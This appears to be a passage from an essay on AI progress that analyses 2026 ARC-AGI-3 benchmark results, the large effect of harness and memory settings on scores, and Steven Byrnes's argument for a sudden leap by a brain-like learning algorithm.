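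The companies reply that inefficient training may not matter, because a developer trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. They argue that how quickly the finished model learns within a session matters more. Models have recently done very well on this measure. ARC Prize compared Astra with members of the public on its puzzle games. On 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it used about half as many.

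ARC Prize, which runs the test, had expected people to keep their advantage in this kind of efficiency. It now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which frontier models perform about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. This is strong evidence against the idea that language models can never learn a new task from a few attempts. But people come to these games without thousands of hours of practice on similar puzzles, and outsiders don't know how much practice Astra had. If Astra had a lot, it would resemble Sutskever's first student.

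### From under 1% to over 99%

ARC-AGI-3, the test Astra did so well on, consists of puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach that goal. People can solve all the games. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. A model that solves a level with twice as many actions as the human baseline gets only about a quarter of the credit.

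The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every frontier model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. The best score was 0.50%. By July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Astra scored 62.7% in early September. All these scores are on private games and used ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

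ARC Prize calls Astra's result "a noticeable step-function change". Compared with the trend on the same test, though, it was not very far ahead. The best score had risen by about 7.4 points a month from March to July. Astra's gain of 32.5 points therefore equalled 4.4 months of progress and came after about six weeks, which makes a discontinuity of roughly three months. (With such a short record, a different trend line would give a different answer.)

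Several abilities improving together could also explain the whole rise. ARC Prize says the games test four things: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning with execution. If a model were equally good at all four and its score were their product, the scores of 0.5%, 7.8%, 30.2% and 62.7% would correspond to about 27%, 53%, 74% and 89% on each ability. Those gains are rapid, but none stands out as the point where a model gained a missing ingredient. This is only an illustration, because the real scores measure efficiency rather than the chance of success.

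The harness results are more informative, because they come closer to a controlled experiment. Developers kept a model the same and changed the software around it:

| Model | Before | After | Games | Who measured the "after" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | Public, before and after | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 100% | Hidden before, public after | NVIDIA |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | Hidden, before and after | ARC Prize |

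OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the first change. The official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deleted messages with summaries. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize answered that it leaves companies' own settings out of its official scores to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize has since decided to report results both with and without those settings.

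Astra's improvement is the most reliable of the three, because ARC Prize measured it on hidden games. The two scores in the table used different amounts of reasoning, but with reasoning set to maximum for both, Astra still rose from 62.7% to 98.6%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness even with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. It also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many news reports did, because they came from different harnesses.

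NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent software raised Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, but this result is harder to interpret. The 30% matches ARC Prize's score on hidden games, while NVIDIA measured the 100% on the 25 public ones. The public games can be easier, since Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% officially, and developers can study them while designing their software. NVIDIA also added several things at once, including a lasting memory, tools for running code and a supervisor that intervenes when progress stalls. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a very similar claim for Opus 5 with its own software, and both companies were measuring their own products.

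If these claims hold up, Opus 5 already had most of the necessary ability in July, and the later jump to nearly 100% owed a lot to how the software handled memory. The effect of memory also depended on the model, since better memory brought Astra almost to a perfect score but left Sol at 38%, even on the public games. In the product model, memory was Astra's only weak factor on this test but one of several for Sol. Whether an ingredient causes a leap therefore depends partly on when someone supplies it.

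This kind of memory is a modest version of continual learning, since it lasts for one game and doesn't change the weights. Still, keeping the model's own reasoning was enough to raise the score from 63% to 99%. In September, someone who knew only the standard scores might have concluded that models needed a new learning algorithm to improve that much.

Other companies also caught up within about ten weeks, as Christiano would expect in a competitive industry. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% on 13 October, less than six weeks after Astra's release, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on 9 November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 100% on 17 November. These scores may come from the companies' own harnesses, so they show that the companies caught up, but not how much the models themselves improved after Astra.

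Smaller models on the same list remain close to zero. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the previous version of the test, only about ten points below Gemini 4 Argon, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Differences between harnesses may explain part of this gap. ARC-AGI-3 may also have a threshold below which a moderately worse model gets hardly any credit.

The jump is limited evidence about planning in general. ARC Prize says that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. In the games, an action always has the same effect, the goal doesn't change partway through, and a failed attempt does little harm. Models have improved quickly at other unfamiliar games too. Epoch AI reported in October that models that could barely beat the card game Slay the Spire a few months earlier now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting,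 but at most 20% at the hardest. Success on real office and research tasks has so far risen much more slowly than the ARC-AGI-3 scores.

### An algorithm nobody has found

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks all these improvements concern the wrong kind of system. In 2025 he argued that language models will never become superintelligent, and that a different kind of AI will do so very suddenly. His argument goes roughly like this:

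1. The human cortex, the brain's large outer layer, runs more or less one learning algorithm across about 100 million similar units.
2. The design of the whole brain fits into a small genome, so the algorithm must be fairly simple.
3. The same brain design enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets, although it did not evolve for any of them.
4. So there is a fairly simple algorithm for general intelligence. Language models lack it, and get most of their ability by imitating human writing.
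5. An AI with this algorithm would have to work its way up to human understanding without that shortcut, so it would seem useless for a long time. Once it got there, it would need little further work to go beyond people.

Byrnes guesses that the final stage would take up to 30 person-years of research and no more than two calendar years. He also expects such an AI to need about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card, even for training. The rise would be sudden, even without AI improving itself, because the hard part of the work would come before anybody noticed the results.

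This is a version of the older argument for a core of intelligence, and Byrnes adds a reason why the leap would come without warning. Language models were useful long before they could plan, because they could imitate people who plan. Developers of a system that learned everything from its own experience would have no such intermediate products to sell. Christiano's argument that a slightly worse version comes first depends on that version being almost as valuable, and Byrnes thinks it would be worth very little.

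He cites AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human was difficult, but surpassing it took little extra effort. However, AlphaZero could play millions of games in a perfect simulator, and Patel argues that most human work has none. A brain-like AI would have to get experience of business or politics some other way, which could take time even with an excellent algorithm. Byrnes replies that people learn new jobs without a simulator, so the right algorithm could too.

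The estimate of computing power also seems very low. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, around 3,000 times the memory of a high-end gaming card with 32 gigabytes. Byrnes bases his figure on what he thinks the brain computes, not on its number of connections. It is hard to say whether most of those connections are necessary until somebody knows how the cortex works.

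A third objection is that someone would probably have found such a valuable algorithm already. Byrnes accepts that sudden, very profitable breakthroughs are rare, but answers that a simple idea can still be hard to find. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that remains unproven despite a million-dollar prize. But an algorithm that hard to find could also take many more decades, and neuroscientists have already been looking for a long time.

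Byrnes's proposal would replace the whole language model, whereas the other candidates would each repair one weak factor in it. The progress of language models therefore gives little evidence of when the replacement might arrive. This makes his view difficult to test, because decades without a brain-like algorithm would be equally consistent with his argument and with there being no simple algorithm to find.

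He does make one falsifiable prediction. He says language models, even with better training and software, will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. If one did, that would show models can plan and run a project over several years without the ingredient he thinks they lack.
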